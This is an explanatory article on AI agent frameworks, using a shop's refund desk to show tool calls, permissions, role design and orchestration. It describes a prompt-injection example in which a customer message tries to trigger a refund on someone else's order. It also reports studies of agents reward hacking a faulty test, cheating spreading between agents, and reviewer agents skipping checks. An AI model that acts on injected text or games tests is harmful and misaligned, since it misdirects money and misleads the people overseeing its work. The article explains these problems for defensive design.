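# Role-based frameworks for AI agents and their use of outside tools: assigning roles, ordering steps and controlling permissions

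## How an agent framework turns a model's text into actions

An agent framework is a software library that connects a language model to outside tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment system, and carries out the actions specified in the model's text. CrewAI, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and the OpenAI Agents SDK are among the best known.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If it writes "I have refunded your order", that does not issue a refund. To turn this text into actions, an agent framework reads the model's output, finds the action it calls for, runs the code for that action and passes the result back to the model, which can then continue.

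An *agent* is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools and see their results. A *tool* is a function or outside service that an agent may ask the framework to run. An agent's *role* is its job, which in practice means its written instructions and its list of tools. In a system with several agents, or fixed steps between them, *orchestration* is deciding which agent or step runs next and what information it receives.

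In CrewAI, a developer defines each role in a small configuration file, with fields for the role's title, goal, backstory, model and tools. CrewAI's published sample project has a "seasoned researcher" with a web-search tool and a "meticulous analyst" with no tools. The backstories may affect how the two write, but the tool lists limit what they can do. Whatever text the analyst's model produces, the framework has no search function to run for it. OpenAI's library uses less role-play. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* describes an agent there as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) plus access to particular tools.

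### Where the frameworks came from

LangChain began in 2022 as a library for chaining model calls together. In 2023 researchers tried assigning roles to models. CAMEL paired a model acting as user with one acting as assistant, and MetaGPT imitated a software company, with a product manager, an architect and engineers. Microsoft released AutoGen, a library for conversations between agents, that same year. CrewAI followed, with a repository that ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to October 2023. OpenAI published the experimental Swarm in 2024 and replaced it with the Agents SDK in March 2025. LangChain and LangGraph reached version 1.0 in late 2025. Microsoft merged AutoGen with another of its libraries into Microsoft Agent Framework, which entered public preview on October 1, 2025 (Jugo, 2025, *Microsoft Agent Framework*) and reached version 1.0 in April 2026.

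*Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0* reported that AutoGen now gets only security patches and bug fixes. The other libraries, except Swarm, are current in late 2026. Their makers' claims about use are hard to check, so downloads are a better guide, though automated builds inflate them. pepy.tech's *langchain* page shows 157 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, its *langgraph* page 61 million, and its *openai-agents* page 15 million for a similar period. The LangChain and LangGraph counts overlap because LangChain's agents run on LangGraph. Hightower (2026) reports about 10.8 million CrewAI downloads for July, but also roughly twice as many LangChain downloads as pepy.tech, so the two sources can't be used to rank CrewAI against the Agents SDK.

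### The agent loop

The developer first describes each tool to the model. In OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, a tool's definition includes a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and the type of value each one takes. The model receives these definitions as text, and the developer pays for them like the rest of the input.

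The loop then goes as follows:

1. The framework sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the tool descriptions.
2. The model returns either an answer in ordinary text or one or more tool calls. A *tool call* is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments.
3. If there is a tool call, the framework's code runs the matching function and adds the result to the conversation, under an identifier that ties it to the call.
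4. The framework returns to step 1 with the longer conversation.
5. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool calls in it, or when the run reaches its turn limit.

The loop differs little between frameworks. Runkle, in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, describes nearly the same steps for LangChain. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the Agents SDK, adds a handoff as another possible outcome at step 2. A handoff transfers the conversation to another agent, and the loop continues with that agent's instructions and tools.

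The frameworks differ more in what they add around the loop. LangChain lets developers insert their own code at set points in the loop, for example to strip phone numbers from the text before the model receives it, or to pause before a tool call until a person has approved it. LangGraph is for developers who want to lay out the steps themselves, some fixed and some left to an agent. Pozo Ramos's *CrewAI* describes two layers in that framework: crews, which are teams of role-based agents, and flows, which hold the data and control the order of events across one or more crews. CrewAI's own *Introduction* advises developers to start any production system with a flow and use a crew only for a step that needs one.

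A run's *state* is the data it carries from step to step. This includes at least the conversation, and may also include data such as an order number or a running total. The state has to be stored between calls because the model works only from the input sent with each call. OpenAI's newer guide, also called *Running agents*, lists four ways to store the conversation history. In two of them, the developer's side keeps it, either directly in the application or in storage that the SDK reads and writes. In the other two, OpenAI's servers keep it, and the application sends only an identifier and the new message. The guide recommends choosing one method per conversation, because mixing them can put the same messages into the model's input twice.

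A turn limit matters because nothing else guarantees that the loop will end. *Agent loop*, Anthropic's guide to its own agent library, states that without limits the loop runs until the model finishes by itself. That is fine for a narrow task, but an instruction like "improve this codebase" can keep it going for a long time. The library lets developers cap turns and spending, and the guide calls a budget a good default for agents in production. In the Agents SDK, a run that goes over its limit raises an error, and the developer can supply a function that turns the error into a prepared reply. Malformed tool calls and tools that take too long can also raise errors.

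### A refund desk

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 customer messages a day. Of these, 400 ask for a refund, and 24 of the 400 ask for more than $200. All the refund desk examples below use these invented figures.

The desk has three roles. Triage reads incoming messages and sorts them, refunds looks into each claim and decides it, and correspondence writes to customers. Between them they share four tools:

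- `read_message` returns the text of a message and the sender's address.
- `lookup_order` returns what the customer bought, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund.
- `issue_refund` instructs the payment provider to return money to the customer's card.
- `send_email` sends an email from the shop's address.

The first two only read. The other two change something outside the program, and the shop cannot easily undo either.

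One agent could do all three jobs with all four tools, and the loop is easiest to follow that way. A customer writes that the kettle in order 5127 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's program starts a run and gives the agent the number of the new message.

The first call to the model contains the shop's instructions, the four tool descriptions and the message number. The model returns a call to `read_message` with that number. The framework runs the function and appends the customer's text to the conversation. On the second call, the input includes her complaint, and the model returns a call to `lookup_order` for order 5127. The lookup shows that she paid $38, that the parcel arrived three days ago and that she has not received a refund. On the third call, the model returns `issue_refund` with two arguments, 5127 and 38. The function contacts the payment provider and returns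 a confirmation number. On the fourth call, the model returns `send_email` with an address and a short apology, and the framework sends it. On the fifth call, the model returns one line of plain text stating that it has refunded order 5127 and told the customer. That output contains no tool call, so the run ends.

The refund request for one cracked kettle therefore takes five model calls and four tool calls. If all 400 refund requests followed the same steps, the desk would make 2,000 model calls a day on refunds alone. Within each run, every call would have a longer input than the one before it.

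The turn limit also has to fit the task. According to Anthropic's guide, the count should include every turn with tool calls, plus one for the closing text, which gives five here. With a limit of three, the framework would stop after issuing the customer's refund but before sending her the email. A turn limit stops the loop but doesn't undo completed actions, so a developer who sets one needs to know what an unfinished run has already done. If the shop's program restarted the run from the beginning, only the record of the first refund could prevent a second $38 refund.

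Order matters within a single turn too. A model can return several tool calls at once, and OpenAI advises developers to write their code assuming it will. This saves time when the calls only read data. But a model that returned `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` together would have set the refund amount before receiving the price. OpenAI's interface has a setting that allows at most one call per turn, and developers have reason to use it in systems that move money.

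### The model proposes and the program acts

In the third turn above, the model only produced the name of a tool and two numbers. Ordinary program code, which the shop's developers wrote and can read, matched the name to a function and contacted the payment provider with the shop's credentials. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a unit of an Aalto University programming course, includes this division among its learning objectives. The model selects a tool, and the application inspects, validates and executes the request.

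The keys for outside services never need to appear in the model's input, because the program's code, not the model, contacts those services. A CrewAI project, for instance, keeps the keys in a settings file separate from the files that hold the agents' instructions.

So the shop can enforce limits in code, whatever the model writes. Before it contacts the payment provider, `issue_refund` can check that the order exists, that it belongs to the person who sent the message, and that the refund is no more than she paid minus any earlier refund, and no more than $200. If a check fails, the function returns an error instead of a confirmation number, and the error goes into the conversation as the tool's result. With the invented figures, the $200 limit would send 24 requests a day to a member of staff and leave 376 to the agent.

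The shop could instead write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, and the model would probably comply nearly every time. But the model also reads the customer's messages, and a persuasive one could lead it to break the rule. The check inside the function compares two numbers, so no wording changes the result. Rules therefore belong in code whenever code can express them, and the instructions should cover matters that code cannot judge, such as whether a complaint about a kettle is plausible.

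However, code can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote. Five refunds of $190 on the same order would each pass a cap of $200 per refund, but the check against what the customer paid would stop them. A correctly formed call can also contain a wrong value. OpenAI's interface has a strict mode that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema, and the company recommends leaving it on. Strict mode would block the word "everything" where the schema requires a number, but it would allow 3,800 in place of 38 unless the schema set a maximum.

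A simpler way to handle some of these cases is to leave the model fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for arguments that the program already has, and gives a refund as an example. If the application has the order number from an earlier step, the code should supply it, and the refund tool should not ask the model for it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because nothing a customer writes can then redirect the refund to a different order. Similarly, if the code fills in the `send_email` address with that of the person who wrote, the agent cannot write to anyone else.

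All of this matters more because of *prompt injection*, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Step 3 of the loop adds tool results to the same conversation as the genuine request. When the tool is `read_message`, the result is whatever a stranger typed. A customer could add a line below her complaint saying that the shop's manager has also approved a refund on order 6001, and the model might return a call for it. The payment provider could not distinguish this request from a genuine one, because it would arrive with the shop's valid key. The ownership check in `issue_refund` would block the refund if order 6001 belonged to someone else.

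Code can check some tools' arguments more easily than others. The arguments of `issue_refund` are an order and an amount, which code can compare with the shop's records. A tool that runs any database command the model writes is much harder to check, because the argument is itself a small program. For an email, code can set the recipient, but it cannot easily tell whether the body promises a replacement that the shop does not stock. Proposing and acting are still separate steps in both cases, but the separation is less useful to the developer.

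It also matters whose code carries out the action, because a shop can run its own checks before a call only if the call passes through code it controls. OpenAI describes three arrangements in a comparison of its products. With the Agents SDK, the loop runs inside the developer's application, which controls storage, approvals and tools. With the Responses API, the developer calls the model directly and may write the loop from scratch, though OpenAI can host some of the tools. With the Agents API, OpenAI runs the loop and saves its progress. Other tools run on third-party servers, often reached through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for finding and calling outside tools. Even under the Agents API, tools can be functions in the customer's own application, so the shop could let OpenAI run the loop and keep `issue_refund`, with its four checks, on its own machines.

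## Deciding how many agents to use and writing their roles

A developer can give a job to one agent with a long tool list, or divide it among several agents with shorter lists. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends trying one agent first. The company, which makes the Claude models, has seen developers spend months on elaborate designs and then get the same results by improving a single agent's instructions.

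There are four main reasons to split the work anyway. Agents can work in parallel, each can have its own permissions, each can start with a short, relevant input, and one can review what another has done. Most published measurements concern parallel work.

### Parallel work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the best-known success with multiple agents. A lead agent divides a research question and starts helper agents that search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, the multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

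It's unclear how much of that gain came from dividing the work. Teams use many more tokens, the word fragments that providers count and bill for. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the team might have closed part of the gap.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving every design the same prompts, tools and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents under a coordinator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

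| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but given that spread, the records of individual runs are more informative. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. A typical Minecraft task was to find a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, which a single agent did in three turns. When a team did it, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time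 and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. But six benchmarks are too few to separate this effect from that of task structure, since the Minecraft tasks were both sequential and above the threshold. The statistical model built on these results picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations but explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better for choosing a design than for predicting how well it will do. The agents' language models also date from 2025 or earlier. Better models should exceed the 45% threshold on more tasks, though they may also coordinate better.

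Opinion has changed most about coding. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argued that parallel agents make small decisions that conflict. If two agents split the work of cloning the game Flappy Bird, one might build a background in the style of Super Mario while the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the original request helps only partly, because neither sees the other's choices. Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that some teams of agents now work in production, provided that only one agent writes and the others advise, search or review. He still considers free-form swarms of agents mostly a distraction. Both essays rest on the company's experience and contain no controlled comparison.

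Some large teams do write in parallel. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier proof by dozens of agents and a researcher took 11 days and three times as many output tokens. The difference can't be attributed to team size alone, because the later team had a newer model and began with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier proof, and nobody ran a single agent for comparison.

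These projects suit a team because a program can check the pieces. The proof's agents worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so an agent could build on another's lemma without knowing how the other found it. Yan likewise says that the compiler and similar demonstrations have a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most software lacks. Even with Lean, the agents needed a shared database to claim tasks and log finished work. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done.

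Searching for security flaws is also easy to divide among agents, since each can read a different file. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a coordinated team with agents working separately. According to a Chinese account of the study, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), the separate agents found 21 flaws using about 6.5 million output tokens, while the team found 266 using about 27 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but it also searched more code. In the directories that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

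The refund desk doesn't need a team of agents to work in parallel. Its 400 daily requests are mostly unrelated, so the shop can run many copies of the same agent. Within one request, the steps depend on each other, because the agent needs the price before it can issue the refund and has to issue the refund before it sends the email. The office tasks in Kim and colleagues' study are the closest match, and on those, teams ranged from slightly better to somewhat worse than a single agent.

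Copies can still interfere with each other if they share a resource, such as a daily refund budget. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four settings in which several users' agents shared a resource. In all four, the group did worse with one agent per user than with one agent serving everybody.

### Tokens, delay and lost information

In Anthropic's 2025 data, an agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. In the company's 2026 guide, this ratio is 3 to 10 for equivalent tasks. Kim and colleagues found a ratio of 1.6 to 6.2 for the same performance, lowest for agents that never communicate and highest for the mixed design. These estimates agree fairly well, although they come from different tasks.

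*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development tasks, the number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total token use kept growing with team size, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall.

By a rough count, one agent at the refund desk needs five model calls to refund a cracked kettle. With three roles in a fixed order, triage needs two calls (one to request the message and one to report the label), refunds needs three and correspondence needs two. That is seven model calls for the same four tool calls, or 2,800 model calls a day instead of 2,000. The increase is well below Anthropic's range because these agents don't discuss anything. If the refunds agent had to ask triage what a customer meant, each question would add calls for both agents.

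Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running helper agents and their tool calls in parallel instead of one after another. Even so, it warned in a later guide that teams often take longer overall than a single agent, because they do so much more computation. The three refund roles could not run in parallel, because they would have to wait for each other.

Information also gets lost between agents. A single agent has the whole conversation, while an agent in a team may get only another agent's summary. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she would prefer a replacement to a refund. If the triage agent passes on only "damaged item, order 5127", the refunds agent could follow its instructions and still issue a refund instead of arranging a replacement. Agents also use tokens to coordinate. When Anthropic divided software work among a planner,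 an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, it found that they used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

Anthropic therefore advises dividing work by the information each task needs rather than by type of activity. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the feature's purpose. Two agents researching different markets can work separately.

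### Limited context and separate permissions

A model's *context window* limits how much text it can take in at once, and its answers can get worse well before the window is full. In a customer-support example from Anthropic's guide, an order lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to a conversation about a technical fault. A separate lookup agent can instead read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

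It is often simpler to have a tool return less than to add a second agent to summarize its output. For example, `lookup_order` could return only the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund. A separate agent makes more sense when choosing what to keep takes judgement, as with a long, angry email thread.

Long tool lists cause similar trouble. Anthropic has seen models struggle to choose the right tool when they have about 20 or more, especially if the tools cover unrelated systems. It suggests trying a search function before splitting the agent. The function loads tool descriptions on demand, which can cut token use by up to 85%. The refund desk has only four tools, so the length of its tool list is no reason to divide it.

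Permissions are a better reason to use separate agents. If only the refunds agent has `issue_refund`, the correspondence agent cannot issue refunds. None of the studies above measured this benefit, but it follows from how frameworks execute tool calls. It holds even if the model tries to do something it shouldn't, as long as the agents don't share a powerful credential by some other route.

A single agent can have part of the same protection if, for example, the program withholds `issue_refund` until `lookup_order` has run. But that agent could then both issue refunds and send email in the same conversation. Permissions are the main argument for three roles at this desk, and separating the roles adds about 800 model calls a day. On accuracy alone, the evidence favours starting with one agent.

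### Writing the three roles

Here are the three roles in plain form.

| Role | Instructions | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Read the message. Label it as a refund request, a question or other, and copy out the order number. Do not decide whether a refund is due. | `read_message` |
| Refunds | Look up the order before deciding. Items that arrive damaged qualify for 30 days after delivery. Refund only the item concerned. Refer claims over $200, and any you cannot settle, to staff. | `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` |
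| Correspondence | Tell the customer the decision in no more than 120 words. Give the order number and amount exactly as you receive them. Promise nothing else. | `send_email` |

To avoid the replacement problem, the program should give the refunds agent the customer's original message along with triage's label. But this exposes the agent that can move money to untrusted text, so the checks inside `issue_refund` have to stay.

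CrewAI asks for a role in three pieces, which a developer can write like this:

```yaml
refunds:
  role: Refund assessor
  goal: Decide each claim under the shop's refund policy
  backstory: >
    Look up the order before deciding. Items that arrive damaged
    qualify for 30 days after delivery. Refund only the item concerned.
    Refer claims over $200, and any you cannot settle, to staff.
  tools: [lookup_order, issue_refund]
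```

CrewAI's standard template joins the three text fields into one passage, so they have no special effect on the model. The passage consists of "You are", the role, the backstory, "Your personal goal is:" and the goal, in that order. The backstory field can hold a life story or, as here, the shop's rules. The job for a particular run goes in a separate *task*, which has a description and an expected output. CrewAI adds that text to the model's input too.

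The other two libraries have one text field each. OpenAI calls it `instructions`, and LangChain's function for building an agent, `create_agent`, calls it `system_prompt`. If `RULES` holds the refund instructions, the same role looks like this:

```python
# OpenAI Agents SDK
Agent(name="Refunds", instructions=RULES,
      tools=[lookup_order, issue_refund])

# LangChain
create_agent(model=MODEL, system_prompt=RULES,
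             tools=[lookup_order, issue_refund])
```

In OpenAI's library, `instructions` can also be a function that generates the text for each run, for example to insert today's date. A model applying a 30-day rule needs the date and would otherwise have to guess it.

The fields differ in how firmly they bind the agent:

| What the developer sets | CrewAI | Agents SDK | LangChain | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
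| The job | `role`, `goal`, `backstory` | `instructions` | `system_prompt` | Advises the model |
| Available tools | `tools` | `tools` | `tools` | Code enforces it |
| Form of the answer | `output_pydantic` on the task | `output_type` | `response_format` | Code checks the form but not the truth |
| Length of the run | `max_iter` | `max_turns` | `recursion_limit` | Code enforces it |

Comparing the instructions with this table shows which rules need support outside the instructions. The triage agent's tool list already keeps it from issuing refunds. A fixed list of labels stops it from inventing a fourth category, though it can still choose the wrong one. The $200 limit appears in the refunds agent's instructions, to help it avoid calls that would be rejected, and in `issue_refund`, which enforces the limit. The 120-word limit is only advice unless `send_email` checks the word count. "Promise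 nothing else" will probably remain advice, because it is hard to write code that recognizes a promise.

An agent can also have more tools than the developer listed. If a developer switches on delegation in CrewAI, the framework gives the agent extra tools for assigning work to other agents and asking them questions. The correspondence agent could then request a refund from the refunds agent, which might issue it.

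### Does it help to call the model an expert?

CrewAI's fields prompt users to write descriptions such as "a veteran assessor with 20 years of experience", but the research gives little reason to expect that such descriptions lead to better decisions.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that describing a model as an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%. It did help with style and with refusing harmful requests. In *Playing Pretend* (December 2025), Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School tested six models on difficult questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the relevant subject made no significant difference, except for one Gemini model. Telling it that it was a layperson or a small child generally made its answers worse.

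In an earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. On average, adding a persona did not improve the answers. Some persona usually helped on any single question, but the researchers could not find a reliable way to predict which one.

There is also evidence, mostly from older models, that assigning a role can improve accuracy. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong and colleagues (2023) raised ChatGPT's score on a set of algebra problems from 53.5% to 63.8% by giving it a role to play. They suggested that the role led the model to reason step by step. Newer models often do that unprompted, which may be why the effect is hard to find now.

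All of this work used test questions rather than agents handling refunds. A persona could still be worth having for the correspondence role, where tone is most of the job. For the refunds role, "items qualify for 30 days after delivery" gives the model a fact it couldn't otherwise know, unlike "20 years of experience". Yan calls "you're a senior software engineer" gimmicky and would rather work on giving the model the right information, which seems correct on this evidence.

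### Is a reviewer an independent check?

A fourth agent could review refund decisions before they take effect. Yan's 2026 essay has the most encouraging figures for this kind of role. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it starts without Devin's conversation. It then has to work out what the code does from the code alone, and it can question an instruction that Devin simply followed. Yan doesn't give the number of false alarms or missed bugs, and his company sells both agents.

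A fresh conversation removes only one source of shared error. If the reviewer uses the same model, it may misread the refund policy in the same way. If it reads only the refunds agent's summary, it can't discover that the order was eight months old. A useful reviewer for the desk would call `lookup_order` itself and compare the result with the customer's original words, but it wouldn't need access to `issue_refund`.

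Reviewers also take shortcuts. Anthropic's guide describes some that run one or two tests, see them pass and approve the work. It recommends giving reviewers specific criteria, requiring them to run every check, and including some cases that should fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two other failures among agents estimating probabilities. In one case, criticism from peers led the group to drop a correct minority view. In the other, later agents in a chain gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Each is a single case and can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

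A reviewing agent can reject cheating without stopping other agents from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, but agents could report the fault or accept the failure. In one experiment, a reviewing agent read each submission, and other agents then saw the submission with the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that were then shown a cheat also cheated. In another experiment, 7% of agents working alone on such problems cheated.

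The reviewer caught nearly every cheat but didn't stop cheating from spreading. Vaid offers two explanations. First, agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission. In a team experiment, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat copied the behaviour. Second, any visible cheat shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied a rejected one. Nobody knows yet whether removing rejected work from the shared record would help, and Vaid suggests testing it.

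The results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another research group found an earlier Claude model copied such behaviour far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't support a ranking of companies. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

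Refund decisions are a different kind of work, but some precautions take so little effort that the shop can adopt them anyway. It can log rejected decisions for staff, separately from any notes that other agents read, and start a new run for each customer message. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation. Those that had seen a cheat accepted the first time broke the rule on the second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the 70% rate fell to 39%.

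The wording of a role may matter here too. Vaid found that 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given one sentence saying that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. An instruction such as "a case is complete when the reviewer approves it" similarly defines success as passing a check. It would be safer for the role to describe a correct refund and for the program to decide when a case is closed.

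### How a bad division shows

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) used *traces*, the recorded sequences of outputs, tool calls and messages, to sort the failures of agent teams into 14 types. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the traces came from seven frameworks, including CrewAI, AutoGen and ChatDev. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in the first 200 or so traces, 41.77% of failures came from the specification of the system and its roles, 36.94% from agents working at cross purposes and 21.30% from poor checking of results. The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, labelled by a language model, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

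These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have done better. They do suggest that a developer whose team of agents is failing should read the role descriptions early.

Duplicated work is the easiest sign to spot. Anthropic's lead research agent once told its helpers to research the semiconductor shortage, without further detail. One helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 helpers for simple questions. Anthropic now has the lead give each helper an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and a clear boundary. It also added effort rules to the lead's instructions, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact. At the refund desk, duplication would mean that two roles call `lookup_order` for the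 same order. A reviewer's one repeated lookup is deliberate, but any others are probably waste.

Agents also act outside their designated roles, which is how *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes one of the types in Cemri and colleagues' scheme. A triage agent that can't issue refunds might still write "this claim qualifies for a full refund" in its report, and the refunds agent may treat the remark as a decision already made. Repeating the prohibition in capital letters may help a little. Restricting the triage agent's output to a label and an order number leaves no place for the remark.

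Missing context is harder to notice, because every agent can appear to be doing its job. The same scheme includes cases where agents withhold information that another agent needs, ignore what another agent has told them, or continue when they should have asked a question. At the desk, each decision would seem reasonable, but customers would write back to say that they had asked for something else. Staff can compare the original message with the text that each later agent received to find where the detail was lost.

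Cemri and colleagues think better models won't fix all of these problems, because capable people in a badly designed organization fail too. Sometimes the fix is to write a fuller role or pass on the whole message. If two agents constantly need each other's information, Anthropic advises combining them. For the refund desk, that could mean merging the triage agent into the refunds agent and keeping correspondence separate.

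## Ordering the steps and passing work between agents

After writing the roles, a developer has to decide when each agent runs and what it receives from the others. The developer can fix the order in code beforehand or let a model choose it during the run. Four arrangements are common, and a developer can combine them.

| Arrangement | What chooses the next step | What the next agent receives | Who gives the final answer | How a mistake spreads |
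|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | The developer's list | The previous step's output | The last agent | Later steps build on it and can't go back |
| Graph with conditions | The developer's code, using the current state | The parts of the state it needs | Whichever step ends the run | Every step that reads the wrong value inherits it |
| Manager agent | The manager's model | The manager's request | The manager | A wrong request misleads a worker, though the manager can try again |
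| Handoffs | The model of the agent in charge | The whole conversation, unless code trims it | The last agent in charge | It stays in the history that later agents read |

### A fixed sequence

Running tasks in sequence is the simplest arrangement and the default in CrewAI. According to CrewAI's *Processes*, tasks run in the order the developer lists them, and each task's output becomes context for the next. The developer can use a task's `context` setting to choose which earlier outputs that task receives.

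In pseudocode, the refund desk could handle every refund request like this:

```python
def handle(message_id):
    case = triage.run(message_id)        # label and order number
    text = stored_text(message_id)       # the customer's own words
    decision = refunds.run(case, text)   # outcome and amount
    correspondence.run(decision)         # emails the customer
```

Each agent still runs its own loop and picks its own tool calls, but no model can skip an agent or change the order. It is also easy to see what each agent receives. The correspondence agent gets only the decision, because the code inside `send_email` fills in the address.

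The drawback is that work only moves forward. Suppose triage copies the order number as 5172 instead of 5127. The refunds agent then looks up another customer's order. It has the customer's message, so it may detect that she wrote about a kettle but the order was for a toaster. Even then, it can't send the case back to triage and can only refer it to staff. If it misses the mismatch, the ownership check in `issue_refund` blocks the payment, and the correspondence agent may tell the customer that the shop has refused her valid claim.

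CrewAI's *Production Architecture* advises developers to always use structured outputs between tasks. These outputs have named fields, such as `outcome` and `amount`, so the next step doesn't have to find the amount in a paragraph.

### A graph of steps with conditions

A graph adds branches and loops to the sequence. In LangGraph, a *node* is a function that performs one step by running either an agent or ordinary code. An *edge* leads from one node to the next. A conditional edge uses a function written by the developer to choose among several next nodes.

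```python
def after_refunds(state):
    return "staff" if state["outcome"] == "referred" else "write"

graph.add_edge(START, "triage")
graph.add_edge("triage", "refunds")
graph.add_conditional_edges("refunds", after_refunds)
graph.add_edge("write", END)
graph.add_edge("staff", END)
```

This graph sends referred claims to the staff queue and all others to the correspondence agent. The outcome that the refunds agent reports affects which route a claim takes, but the agent can't add a third route.

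All nodes in LangGraph share one state. Each node reads what it needs and returns only its changes, which LangGraph merges into the state using a rule for each field. In an example from Context7's summary of LangGraph, LangGraph adds new messages to the end of the conversation list but replaces the user's details when it receives a new value.

The merge rule matters most when nodes run at the same time. For example, one node might look up the order while another looks up the customer's earlier claims, and both add notes to the same field. A rule that appends keeps both sets of notes. Without a rule for that field, LangGraph stops with an error, which is better than silently losing one set.

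Shared state can also spread a mistake further than a sequence would. If triage writes the wrong order number into the state, that number reaches the refunds agent, the correspondence agent and the staff queue. But a developer who finds the mistake has only one value to correct.

CrewAI's equivalent is the flow. In *Flows*, `@start` marks the function that runs first, `@listen` runs a function when another one finishes, and `@router` chooses a branch by returning a label such as "referred". A function can also wait for all of several steps, with `and_`, or respond to any of them, with `or_`. It would be easy to use `or_` where `and_` was needed. In CrewAI's own example of `or_`, the listening function runs twice, once for each step it follows. If that function sent an email, the customer would get it twice.

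CrewAI recommends flows in production because they manage the data passed between steps, make the branches explicit and are easier to trace. The recommendation suits the refund desk, where the shop knows the order of events in advance and needs a model only for the judgements in between.

### A manager agent

A *manager agent* assigns tasks to other agents and collects their results. CrewAI calls this the hierarchical process. The developer supplies either a custom manager agent or a model from which CrewAI builds one. The manager assigns tasks during the run rather than in advance, according to the agents' abilities. It also reviews the outputs and decides when each task is complete.

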